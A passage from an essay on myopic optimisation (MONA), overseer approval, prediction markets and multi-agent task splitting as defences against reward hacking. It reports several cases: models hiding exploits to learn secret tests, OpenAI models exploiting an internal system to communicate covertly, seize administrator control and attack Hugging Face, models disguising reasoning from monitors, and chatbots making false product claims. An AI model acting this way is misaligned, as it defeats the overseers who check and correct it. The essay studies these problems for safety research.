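The developer decides what counts as a single step. If an agent writes its tests and code in one reply, and the overseer scores the whole reply, writing easy tests becomes part of a single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, that could mean very short steps.

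Steps can also be too small, because the purpose of one mouse click is hard to judge. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post about the paper, a reader asked how MONA would work for an agent that operates a computer, and whether the agent would just learn to impress its judges. Shah, a co-author, suggested steps of perhaps a hundred clicks and typed commands, and thought the overseer should see the immediate result of each step. If the overseer of an agent booking a restaurant table carelessly approved a click on the menu, they could approve going back at the next step. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. This is plausible for mistakes that are easy to see and undo, but a bad design choice made early in a long project might not be corrected so quickly.

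Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. The agent then counts the real rewards for the next few steps, plus the overseer's approval of where those steps lead. The horizon cuts off all later rewards, whereas a discount factor reduces them gradually.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent both more capable and more likely to hack, but not always. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looking one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while an agent looking two steps ahead gets −91. This would happen if one path gave rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gave −1, 10 and −100. The first agent would choose the good path because 1 is greater than −1, while the second would choose the bad path because its two-step total is 9 rather than −9. A developer therefore can't assume that a small increase in the horizon will make an agent slightly better at its task.

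### What the overseer would have vetoed

Farquhar and colleagues say a MONA agent would struggle to learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, and might never learn one. The move was baffling, so an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. In Go, that disapproval would only make the agent play worse, but where the reward is less reliable, it would also block harmful plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile for AI far more capable than people.

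A MONA agent could still outperform its overseer by working much faster or, like Carlsmith's adviser, by thinking of a new strategy and explaining it well enough to win approval.

The experiments don't measure how much performance MONA would lose on ordinary long jobs. Two of them had only two steps, the third was a toy problem, and the researchers designed all three so that hacking would increase the reward. In the programming and loan experiments, MONA agents scored lower than ordinary agents on the training reward, as expected, since MONA doesn't maximise total reward. The MONA programming agents did better than ordinary ones only on tests kept out of training. Without a separate measure like that, MONA would look worse to a developer, who might well abandon it.

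### Whether developers need it yet

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could probably notice reward hacks and patch them before any catastrophe. Patching works only if people can see that something is wrong, fix it without breaking the agent, and replace the agent before serious harm occurs. They expected these conditions to fail eventually as AI improved.

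They made an exception for developers who use a monitor's verdict as part of the reward. They said such developers should avoid ordinary full-length training unless they can tolerate agents that hide their reasoning.

Reports from 2026 give some reason to doubt the general advice. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, describes several multi-step hacks. On one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were.

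A more serious case began inside OpenAI, where models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

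OpenAI did not notice the problem for two months, and its patch then failed within days, so the first two conditions for patching did not hold. The outcome fell short of catastrophe, the standard Farquhar and colleagues set, but the margin is smaller than in 2025. Rogero also cites research that supports the exception, in which models trained against monitors of their written reasoning learned to disguise that reasoning while they kept hacking.

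MONA might have helped at OpenAI, since under it a model gains nothing by leaving a message for later use unless an overseer approves of the message. It would have done less to prevent some other common hacks. Rogero describes a review by Cursor, which makes coding software, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up an answer can take a single step, so preventing it depends on what the overseer approves. The evidence that hacking grows with capability is mixed, since stronger models hacked more in some comparisons but less in one.

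No leading developer appears to have announced that it trains its models with MONA. The remedies in Rogero's review are tests that are harder to cheat, monitoring of models' reasoning, and telling models during training that hacking is allowed, so that hacking doesn't teach them to disobey instructions. These are easier to add to existing training than MONA, which would need an overseer to judge every step of work that an automatic test can now score at the end.

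## Should far-sighted approval be tied to outcomes?

An overseer who judges each step but never learns how the steps turned out could be wrong for years. In Hirota and Sunder's laboratory markets, prices drifted when investors couldn't collect the dividend, and approval that nobody checks against results might drift too. Tying approval to outcomes can keep it accurate, but it also gives an agent something to exploit. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen partner did with a summary, hacking returned.

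The coding agent shows how these effects conflict. It can patch a bug for 5 or start tracing the cause, which is worth 8.1. Suppose the overseer undervalues tracing at 4, so the agent patches. The developer then mixes the measured outcome into the approval with weight w, and tracing scores

4(1 − w) + 8.1w

The agent switches to tracing once w is above about 0.24. But it might also be able to disable a test. The overseer sees no value in this, but it would lead to a measured reward of 12 two steps later, or 9.72 after discounting. Disabling the test then scores 9.72w, which overtakes tracing when w reaches about 0.71, so any weight between 0.25 and 0.7 makes the agent trace the cause. If the hack instead produces a measured reward of 100, disabling the test scores highest at any weight above about 0.06, and no weight makes the agent trace the cause. To choose a safe weight, the developer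 would have to know how much measured reward the best hack produces.

The comparison between traders and overseers is inferred from two separate sets of experiments and may not hold. Hirota and Sunder's short-horizon investors depended on one another's expectations, whereas an overseer who tries to judge well might be slightly wrong without the error growing. The traders also wanted the dividend itself and couldn't change it, but a project's measured result is only a proxy for what people want, and the agent may be able to change it. Dividends don't guarantee accurate prices either, since bubbles also form among traders who can collect every dividend.

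### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer sets the approval | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help them finish the job themselves | The agent gains only from steps the overseer could build on | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
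| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Allows plans that the overseer can follow but couldn't produce | The overseer may be mistaken or too easily persuaded |
| Relies on a better forecaster, such as a research team or prediction market | Allows plans that only the forecaster understands | The forecaster may foresee a successful hack and not mention it |
| Finishes the job themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | Tests the step against a result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
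| Has the agent finish the job in a simulator | Allows plans that nobody understands, but not hacks that rely on something missing from the simulator | Otherwise much the same as ordinary training |
| Has the agent finish the job in reality | The highest measured reward | The same as ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The frozen partner is an example of the fourth method.

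The third method can fail because the forecaster is skilled. If a summary in the loan task hints at nationality, a trader in a prediction market may notice and raise the forecast reward from 0.4 towards 1, without having to explain why. The overseer then gives up to 0.6 of extra reward for a hint it doesn't know is there. A less skilled forecaster would do less harm because it would miss the hint.

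The paper also mentions prediction markets as an acceptable source of approval, but the researchers were stricter in a follow-up post about three months later. They warned against an overseer using a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to see the future and then rating whether they like the outcome. This would again reward the agent for bringing about outcomes that people rate highly but wouldn't want if they understood them. MONA gives its full protection only if a trusted person understands how the step is supposed to help.

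### A pilot test of learned approval

Farquhar and colleagues left others to measure which of these methods best balances safety and performance. Heath began this work in the camera game by replacing the perfect approval with two simple models trained on sample runs. One estimated how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to lead to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

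In the best version, the agent did not hack, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Its average reward was −0.36, not much better than the −0.5 it would get by wandering until its 50 moves ran out. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack.

These were short pilot runs of 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Most settings had only one run, and all used the same small game. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to hack. Heath also didn't test the methods in which someone finishes the job and uses the result.

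The approval models also learned from examples of the hack, which a developer won't have if nobody can recognise it.

### Learning from outcomes the agent did not affect

An overseer could instead study finished projects by other people or systems and set a standard before the agent starts work. For example, a senior engineer who has seen fifty rushed patches fail can judge the next one without waiting to see how it turns out. Basing the standard on real results keeps it accurate, and the agent can't influence results that came before it.

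The agent may still find cases that those results don't cover. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation can turn small errors in a score into systematic exploitation. Scores are especially easy to exploit in situations the training examples barely cover. The survey recommends combining limits on the agent, such as keeping it close to trusted behaviour, with changes to the score, such as scoring unfamiliar actions cautiously, because neither is enough alone. Both remedies would also tend to rule out good new strategies, which MONA already makes harder to learn.

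Records of past results can also contain the hack. Suppose earlier agents wrote their own tests, and the record shows only how many tests each project passed. The projects with easy tests will look the most successful. A model trained on that record will approve of easy tests, and a one-step agent will learn to write them. A person reading the same projects might notice that the tests were too easy.

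The record also needs updating as the work changes. If the developer adds the agent's own projects to it, their results start to affect later approval. No single step gets any reward from this, but a hack that succeeds once may receive approval in the next round of training.

### Showing the overseer a simulated outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that asking people to predict outcomes is itself a weakness. When someone rates a shopping chatbot straight after a conversation, the rating depends on what they expect from the purchase, which the chatbot has just influenced. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making a product sound better than it is.

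Their method delays the rating until the rater has seen a simulated outcome. A language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, and then simulates how the purchase turns out. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation don't matter much as long as the chatbot's words don't affect them. In that case, a false claim about a television doesn't change what the television can do in the simulation.

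They trained small Llama models to advise customers who couldn't see the products' features. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did. The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
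|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A benefit of −1 means the person bought something without the feature they needed, 0 means they bought nothing, and 1 means they bought the cheapest suitable product. People were about equally happy with both chatbots at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown the difference.

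Farquhar and colleagues replied that flattery and false claims are single-step hacks, and that showing overseers the outcome encourages multi-step ones. They would keep foresight and use other methods against single-step hacks. Each side's evidence comes from a different situation. Liang's chatbots gave brief advice before the customer acted, which left little room for a longer plan. Hindsight seems better for that sort of job, but the study doesn't show that it would be safe for an agent working on a project for weeks.

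The protection is also incomplete for shopping. The chatbot can't change the simulated facts about a television, but it can influence which television the simulated customer buys. If the simulation checks the resolution but not how long the television lasts, the chatbot isn't penalized for recommending ones that break early. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may miss complicated causes in long, multi-stage processes.

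### Betting on the outcome

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, for example $1, if an event happens, so the price gives a rough estimate of the event's probability. A developer could open a market for each action an agent might take, on whether the project would succeed if the agent took it. Economists call these *decision markets*. Traders lose money when they judge badly, which gives them a reason to be accurate that most overseers don't have.

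*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes several problems with decision markets. These markets still need an eventual outcome to settle the bets. Every action must also have some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. Otherwise, a trader could make the best action look bad at no risk, because nobody can settle a bet on the outcome of an action that was never taken. For an agent with dangerous options, even a small chance of choosing one at random could be unacceptable.

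The prices may also fail to show what an action causes. If governments adopt a health measure only when many people are dying, a market will correctly predict more deaths where the measure is in force, even if the measure saves lives. Similarly, an overseer could underrate a debugging method because engineers use it only on the worst bugs.

Anyone who can influence the project could bet on a result and then bring it about. The agent can exploit the market without trading, by taking steps that traders expect to score well. If the project takes years, traders may not bother with it, as in the experiment where language models bet less accurately on contracts that took two years to pay.

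### Settling a market without an outcome

A market that paid out at its own final price would avoid the wait, but traders would then be predicting only each other. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes such a market as a bubble with no fundamental value.

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that tries to avoid this. Forecasters arrive one at a time, each with some information of their own, and see every earlier forecast. After each forecast, the market may end at random. The last few forecasters get a fixed fee, and the final forecast determines what everyone else earns. If the previous forecast was p, yours is q and the final one is f, you earn

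f ln(q/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If you raise the forecast from 50% to 80%, you earn 0.33 if the final forecast is 90% and lose 0.22 if it is 50%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, which makes it less tempting for everyone to agree on a number without thinking.

The final forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so their forecast can stand in for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each forecaster does best by being honest if they expect everyone else to be honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and have information that is independent of one another's, conditional on the true answer.

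Copies of a single AI model would probably violate the last assumption. If every copy overrates polished progress reports, the last copy will too, and it will reward the others for making the same mistake. An agent that discovered this weakness could exploit the whole market.

Experiments on people suggest that scoring answers without knowing the truth can improve honesty, but not reliably. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes two studies that used a different scoring rule. In one, people who really had to donate gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. The hypothetical figure fell to 47% among people who were told that the scoring rewarded honesty. In the other study, the same approach reduced hypothetical support for a donation from 81% to 66%, closing only about a third of the gap to real support, which was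 40%. Much of the effect may have come from being told that honesty was rewarded, since participants mostly didn't know how the scoring worked.

The review also describes *choice-matching*, which uses an early result to help judge a distant one. People might predict how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. The organisers group people by their answer about 2100, then pay them for their own and their group's accuracy about 2030. Someone who doubts fusion does best by joining the other doubters, provided that people who agree about 2100 also tend to agree about 2030. Questions linked in this way can be hard to find. A study in Warsaw paired questions about solar panels and reforestation, but only 54% of people surveyed thought support for the two went together, and 25% thought the opposite.

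### Arguing until the forecast stops moving

Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, relies on a person's considered opinion instead of an outcome. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a person will eventually think about a question. A second model, the persuader, earns reward for an argument that moves the person's opinion as far as possible from the forecast. The two models repeat this process until the forecast stops changing. The developer then discards the persuader and keeps the predictor, which should give the opinion the person would reach after hearing every relevant argument.

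A person could approve an agent's next step based on how useful they expect it to be. This wouldn't bring back the incentive for long plans, because nobody has to observe what happens next. But the approval depends on the person's opinion, and the persuader's job is to change that opinion.

The persuader must also be myopic. If it cared about later rounds, it could get more reward by releasing information in small pieces. One critic imagined a person guessing how many coins in a huge set had landed heads, counting each unseen coin as half a head. A persuader that revealed one random coin per round would move the guess by half a head every time, and the predictor might never settle on the true answer. Hubinger replied that a persuader would use this strategy only if it considered how its own habits had shaped the predictor, which a myopic causal reasoner wouldn't do. The overseer would therefore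 need the kind of myopic cognition that developers don't yet know how to guarantee in the agent.

Even a stable forecast may be wrong. In the discussion, critics suggested the persuader might convince the person to stop listening, or support a false claim with a second claim that depends on the first. Wei Dai asked what would happen if someone in 1690 had used such a system to decide whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people still haven't settled. Hubinger accepted that a false argument might remain more convincing than any true one, even after the person had heard all the replies.

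*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version on questions with known answers. A model gave an answer and a probability, a second copy argued against that answer, and the first could revise its view up to nine times. Alibaba's Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average across the five sets of questions. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b did worse on four of the five.

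Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies would take part in good faith, and didn't test what a deceptive persuader could do. The first model revised its own opinion, with no person involved, so the experiment also didn't test whether a human's opinion could keep the forecast accurate.

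## Long tasks done by components with short tasks

Designers can value each step of a long job by an overseer's approval, or they can let the components sell the unfinished job to one another, so that each earns what the next will pay to take it over. Computer scientists have built such markets out of simple programs since the 1980s. More recently, developers have split long jobs among language-model agents, usually with a plan or a coordinator instead of prices.

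### Programs that trade the right to act

In the 1980s, the computer scientist John Holland proposed a learning system made of many rules of the form "in this situation, do that". The rules bid for the right to act. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules that acted just before it, and the rule acting when a reward arrives collects it.

Suppose rule C usually collects 10, so it can bid 8. Rule B, which sets up the situation C needs, receives that 8 and can bid 6. Rule A, which sets up B's situation, receives the 6. *Stochastic Market Games* (2022) describes how such payments form chains, so that rules can learn from a reward that arrives long after they act. Holland's method is called the *bucket brigade*, after the line of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire.

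In practice, the chains rarely grew longer than a few rules. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blame this on how Holland's rules shared rewards. Many rules could be active at once, and those active when a reward arrived usually split it. A rule could therefore profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action made things worse.

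Their own system, Hayek, shares its name with the economist Friedrich Hayek and has stricter rules:

- One program at a time owns the whole world. Only the owner can act on it, collect rewards from it and sell it.
- Before each turn, every program works out what state its actions would lead to and bids what it thinks that state is worth, up to the amount of money it has.
- The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, and then sells to the winner of the next auction. An owner who doesn't want to sell can outbid everyone, which costs nothing because it pays itself.
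- Rich programs create mutated copies of themselves, and programs that lose their starting capital disappear.

One of the test problems was Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid until a marked car can leave. In one solution, three programs acted once each and a fourth acted twice:

| Program | Actions | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 14 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
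| A1011 | 15 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| A1006 | 20 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| A1198 | 22 | 13.741 | 13.853 | 0.112 |
| A1198 | 35 | 13.853 | 13.000 | −0.853 |

The last program overbid slightly, since solving the puzzle paid only 13, but it made money on other puzzles. The profits add up to 6.251, which is the reward minus the first bid. The first program made its profit 92 actions before the puzzle paid anything.

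The system's foresight is in the bids. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) describes how the price in an earlier version of the system came to estimate the future reward from letting a program act. Bankruptcy keeps the bids accurate, because a program that regularly pays too much for a position runs out of money.

Bankruptcy also means that Hayek wasn't strictly myopic. It acted as an outer loop that selected programs by the wealth they accumulated over many auctions, so a program that lost money in one auction to make more in a later one would also have survived.

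### What happens without the rules

In one test of breaking the rules, Baum and Durdanovic chose each winner by lottery, with better odds for higher bids. A program that owned the world could then lose a valuable position to a low bidder, so it was no longer guaranteed a fair price. This version never solved a block-stacking problem with more than six blocks, while the normal version solved problems with hundreds.

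Trades also had to conserve money, so that whatever one program paid, another received. Under that rule, a newcomer can make a lasting profit only by getting more reward from the world. When new programs arrived with money from outside, or a bug created money, the programs learned to collect that money and stopped solving problems together. When a tax drained too much money, the surviving programs behaved almost at random.

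An overseer's approval has no such limit. An overseer can give one component a high score without taking anything from another, so nothing automatically stops scores from drifting upwards.

### What Hayek could and couldn't solve

In the block-stacking problem, the programs had to copy a tower of coloured blocks with very little room to put blocks down. They earned a reward only when the copy was complete and one of them declared it finished. In the best run, Hayek solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block towers, using hundreds of programs in sequence. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried solved problems with at most eight blocks.

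Much of that success came from a hand-written function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Most programs bid roughly in proportion to this count. Without the function, Hayek found a rough substitute and solved towers of about 50 blocks. With an extra instruction that made gradual improvement easier, it found the exact count, but the calculation was so slow that after a week it could reliably solve only 20-block towers. Training also started with tiny problems and moved to larger ones only as Hayek improved, so the programs could learn the value of a good position when the reward was only a few steps away.

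Hayek had more trouble with Rubik's cube. It learned to solve 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns, but after a few days it stopped improving. The closer a cube is to being solved, the longer the sequence of turns needed to make progress without undoing earlier work. Halfway through such a sequence, the cube has fewer correct pieces than before, so a buyer that counts them would pay less for it. A single program therefore had to find the whole sequence by itself, and long sequences were too hard to find by mutation.

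### When a bid equals the true value of acting

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when bidding like this leads to the best overall behaviour. They use a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A program's own bid affects whether it wins but not how much it pays, so it does best by bidding exactly what winning is worth to it. The winner's profit is

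r + γ × (next winning bid) − (second-highest bid now)

The first two terms have the same form as the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with the next bid in place of the next state's value. Chang and colleagues proved that if every program bids the true long-run value of its action, no program can gain by changing its bid. The program with the best action then always bids the highest.

To make payments balance as well, the system needs at least two copies of every program. Suppose the coding agent has found the cause of the bug. One program can fix the cause and earn 10, and another can patch the bug and earn 5. With one copy of each, the fixer wins and pays 5. If that 5 goes to the program that found the cause, and γ is 0.9, finding the cause was worth only 4.5. Patching earlier would have earned 5, so no program looks for causes. With two fixers, both bid 10, the winner pays 10, and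 finding the cause is worth 9.

Paying the seller the highest bid while charging the buyer the second-highest would avoid that problem but create a worse one. A lone fixer could bid 1,000 and pay only 5, while the seller collected 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They tested for it with a row of six positions and a reward at the far end. Under this payment rule, the program for moving away from the reward learned to outbid the program for moving towards it. The programs learned fastest when each had a copy and sellers received exactly what buyers paid.

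The theorem shows that correct bids are stable, but wrong bids can be too. Suppose acting is worth 1 to one program and 2 to another. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays 0, and the second would have to pay 100 to win. Neither can gain by changing its bid. Copies make this less likely, because they give each program a rival to which acting is worth the same amount.

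The bidding in this system is trained myopically. Each program learns only from its profit on the current sale, and later rewards affect it only through the price. But the test problems were small, and in the most complicated one, Chang and colleagues supplied ready-made skills for opening a door and walking to either of two goals. The bidders only had to learn which skill to use, which they did well. When the reward moved to the other goal, they adapted much faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills.

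These markets also need memory when the present state doesn't reveal everything that matters. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a version of Hayek with one bit of memory, which programs could set for later programs to read. That was enough to solve a toy problem in which two places looked identical, but the paper concludes that the method needed much more work before it could scale.

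Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, want to revive the approach. They would divide the world into many goods, so that programs could work in parallel and each would only have to value the goods it used. They suggest using such markets to train language models to reason, and using language models to run markets in information that would help people give better feedback. They acknowledge that computing prices for many goods at once is often too hard. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas.

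### How errors add up

Developers who split jobs among language-model agents usually do it for reliability, speed or cost. They take ordinary models, which haven't had myopic training, and give each one a short task. Their results show how well splitting works, but not whether myopic components would do as well.

Reliability matters because small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the job, it completes 100 steps with probability

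0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

It completes 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

Now suppose a checker looks at every step, catches 90% of the errors, and has the agent try again. About one step in 1,000 still goes wrong, so the agent completes 100 steps 90% of the time and 1,000 steps 36% of the time. With the check, the agent can do jobs about ten times as long at the same reliability. Each step has to be checked before the next one starts, because later agents will build on any mistake that gets through.

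This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. Real agents often notice and undo their mistakes, which is one reason they can do longer jobs than the calculation suggests.

### A million moves without a mistake

Voting can also reduce errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask a model the same question repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and its mistakes all go to one rival answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

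1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, this gives:

| Lead needed (k) | Wrong steps | Chance of a million steps with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The lead in votes needed to accept an answer grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps in the job, so very long jobs don't need many more votes per step than moderately long ones. Voting works best on single steps. If each agent did 100 steps at a time, two correct agents would have to agree on all 100, and the expected cost would rise exponentially with the number of steps per agent.

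Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In an earlier test, leading models working alone mostly failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves. The researchers' system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and correctly made all 1,048,575 moves needed for 20 disks. Each call gave the model only the current position, the previous move and the instructions, and the model returned one move and the resulting position. The system accepted an answer once it led by three votes. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs of faulty reasoning.

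All the foresight came from the instructions, which included the strategy for solving the whole puzzle. The experiment therefore tested whether agents could carry out a plan, not whether they could make one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where agents voted on how to split the problem as well as on the answers.

Voting also fails at any step where the model is usually wrong. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the wrong answer reaches a three-vote lead first 77% of the time, and requiring a bigger lead makes this more likely. One such step in a million is enough to spoil the solution. Encouragingly, two runs on 10,000 sample steps had no errors in common, but in the full run a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds.

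Copies of a model can agree for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. In experiments described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their code branches the same name.

### When more agents help

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of organising agents on more realistic work, since few real jobs come with a complete plan. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, and gave teams the same total computing budget as single agents.

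The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On web browsing, agents that shared findings directly did 9% better. On a planning game in which each step limits the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. These are relative changes, so a team that did 70% worse got less than a third of the single agent's score.

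Checking also mattered here, since by Kim and colleagues' measure errors grew 17-fold when agents worked separately without checks and 4-fold when a coordinator checked their results. Teams tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. More tasks will pass that threshold as AI models improve, but the threshold comes from a statistical model that explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

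The equal budget makes for a fair test of the team design, but it leaves each agent in a team with less compute. A developer willing to spend more could get better results from a team than these.

Splitting a job doesn't always require separate agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) finds that one agent with a library of skills can do about as well as a team of agents while using far fewer tokens. This stops working when the library gets too large, mainly because the agent confuses similar skills, though grouping the skills helps. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that, for agents that deal with users, a multi-agent design needs evidence to justify it. Both findings are inconvenient for anyone who wants myopic components for safety, because the cheaper design is often a single agent that sees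 the whole job.

Teams do better at searching. Anthropic gave 45 agents running its Claude Mythos Preview model a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 pieces of software. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds were in places the separate agents weren't told to search, and excluding those, the two methods found flaws at similar rates. Both searches found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both was worthwhile. The team's agents also built their own tools and specialised, but one agent missing a flaw didn't spoil the others' work.

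### Jobs that resist splitting

Components struggle when the information for one decision is spread among them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. Facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, the best model, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts that a group held between them was right nearly every time, so the difference directly measures how much accuracy was lost by splitting the facts.

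Jobs whose parts keep affecting one another are also hard to split. Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. Teams of older models wrote conflicting code and then abandoned much of it. Most newer models avoided conflicts by hardly touching each other's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined most of their work. All the games were bad, and naming one agent as chief executive made little difference. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, so a single agent might have done no better.

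Long jobs also fail for reasons that checking individual steps can't fix. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 3,100 attempts at progressively longer tasks by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, which are now well behind the best. As the tasks grew, bad plans and forgotten instructions came to cause most of the failures. In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. A checker that tested only whether the deletion had worked would have approved it. Agents with short tasks have less to keep track of, but some part of the system still has to keep track of the need for the backup.

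The best jobs to split are those where someone can check each piece without knowing the rest. A formal mathematical proof is close to ideal, because a program can verify each intermediate result and later steps can then rely on it. That makes the proof easier to carry out, but someone still has to decide which intermediate results are worth proving. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay made a similar objection to their treatment of scientists as people with short-term goals. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and until then it wasn't obvious that the outline would be useful.

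### Can people with short-horizon AI keep up?

Myopic components would be much easier to adopt if people using them could compete with AI that plans far ahead. Barak and Edelman think people directing short-term AI could do this. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed a similar arrangement, in which many specialised AI services replace one general agent.

Barak and Edelman contrast an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser suggests a decision and explains how it would improve something people can measure, such as market share. The chief executive follows a strategy too complicated to explain, so people have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman expect such strategies to add little, because the world is hard to predict. They also argue that people can use good ideas they couldn't have thought of, since checking an idea is usually easier than finding it.

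They also expected long-horizon training to be difficult. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 actions without reaching one, so the agent rarely gets a reward to learn from. This has been less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2022, at least in coding and mathematics, where reinforcement learning now works well on long tasks.

So far, Barak and Edelman have been right that AI would do best at work people can judge on its own merits. But their definition of short-term is broad enough to include winning a chess game, designing a bridge, and writing software to a specification. If an agent spends a week writing a program that passes its tests, that task counts as short-term, even if the agent's training rewarded early actions for results thousands of steps later. The agent's success supports their prediction, but it doesn't show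 that components rewarded for one step at a time could do the same work equally well.

Human direction also takes time. If a job has 1,000 steps and a person spends five minutes reviewing each one, the review takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. A competitor who lets an agent run unsupervised and tests only the result saves that time. Dividing the job into larger steps reduces the number of reviews but makes each one harder. AI reviewers would be faster, but much of the foresight would then come from them.

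Competition may also push developers towards longer horizons because some faults only appear late. Running a program reveals faults that a reviewer can miss by reading it, and a month of real use reveals more. A developer who keeps finding faults late will want to train on those later results, and each time they do, the component's horizon gets longer.

A coordinator could plan for the long term while the other components remain short-sighted. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues favour building capable systems from deliberately limited agents. They warn that a coordinator with general abilities and access to everything would bring back the single powerful agent that the design was meant to avoid. They suggest giving coordinators narrow instructions, having several check one another, and sending critical decisions to people. These limits may reduce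 performance somewhat, since the largest gain Kim and colleagues found came from a team with a central coordinator.

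## Does the safety of the parts carry over to the whole?

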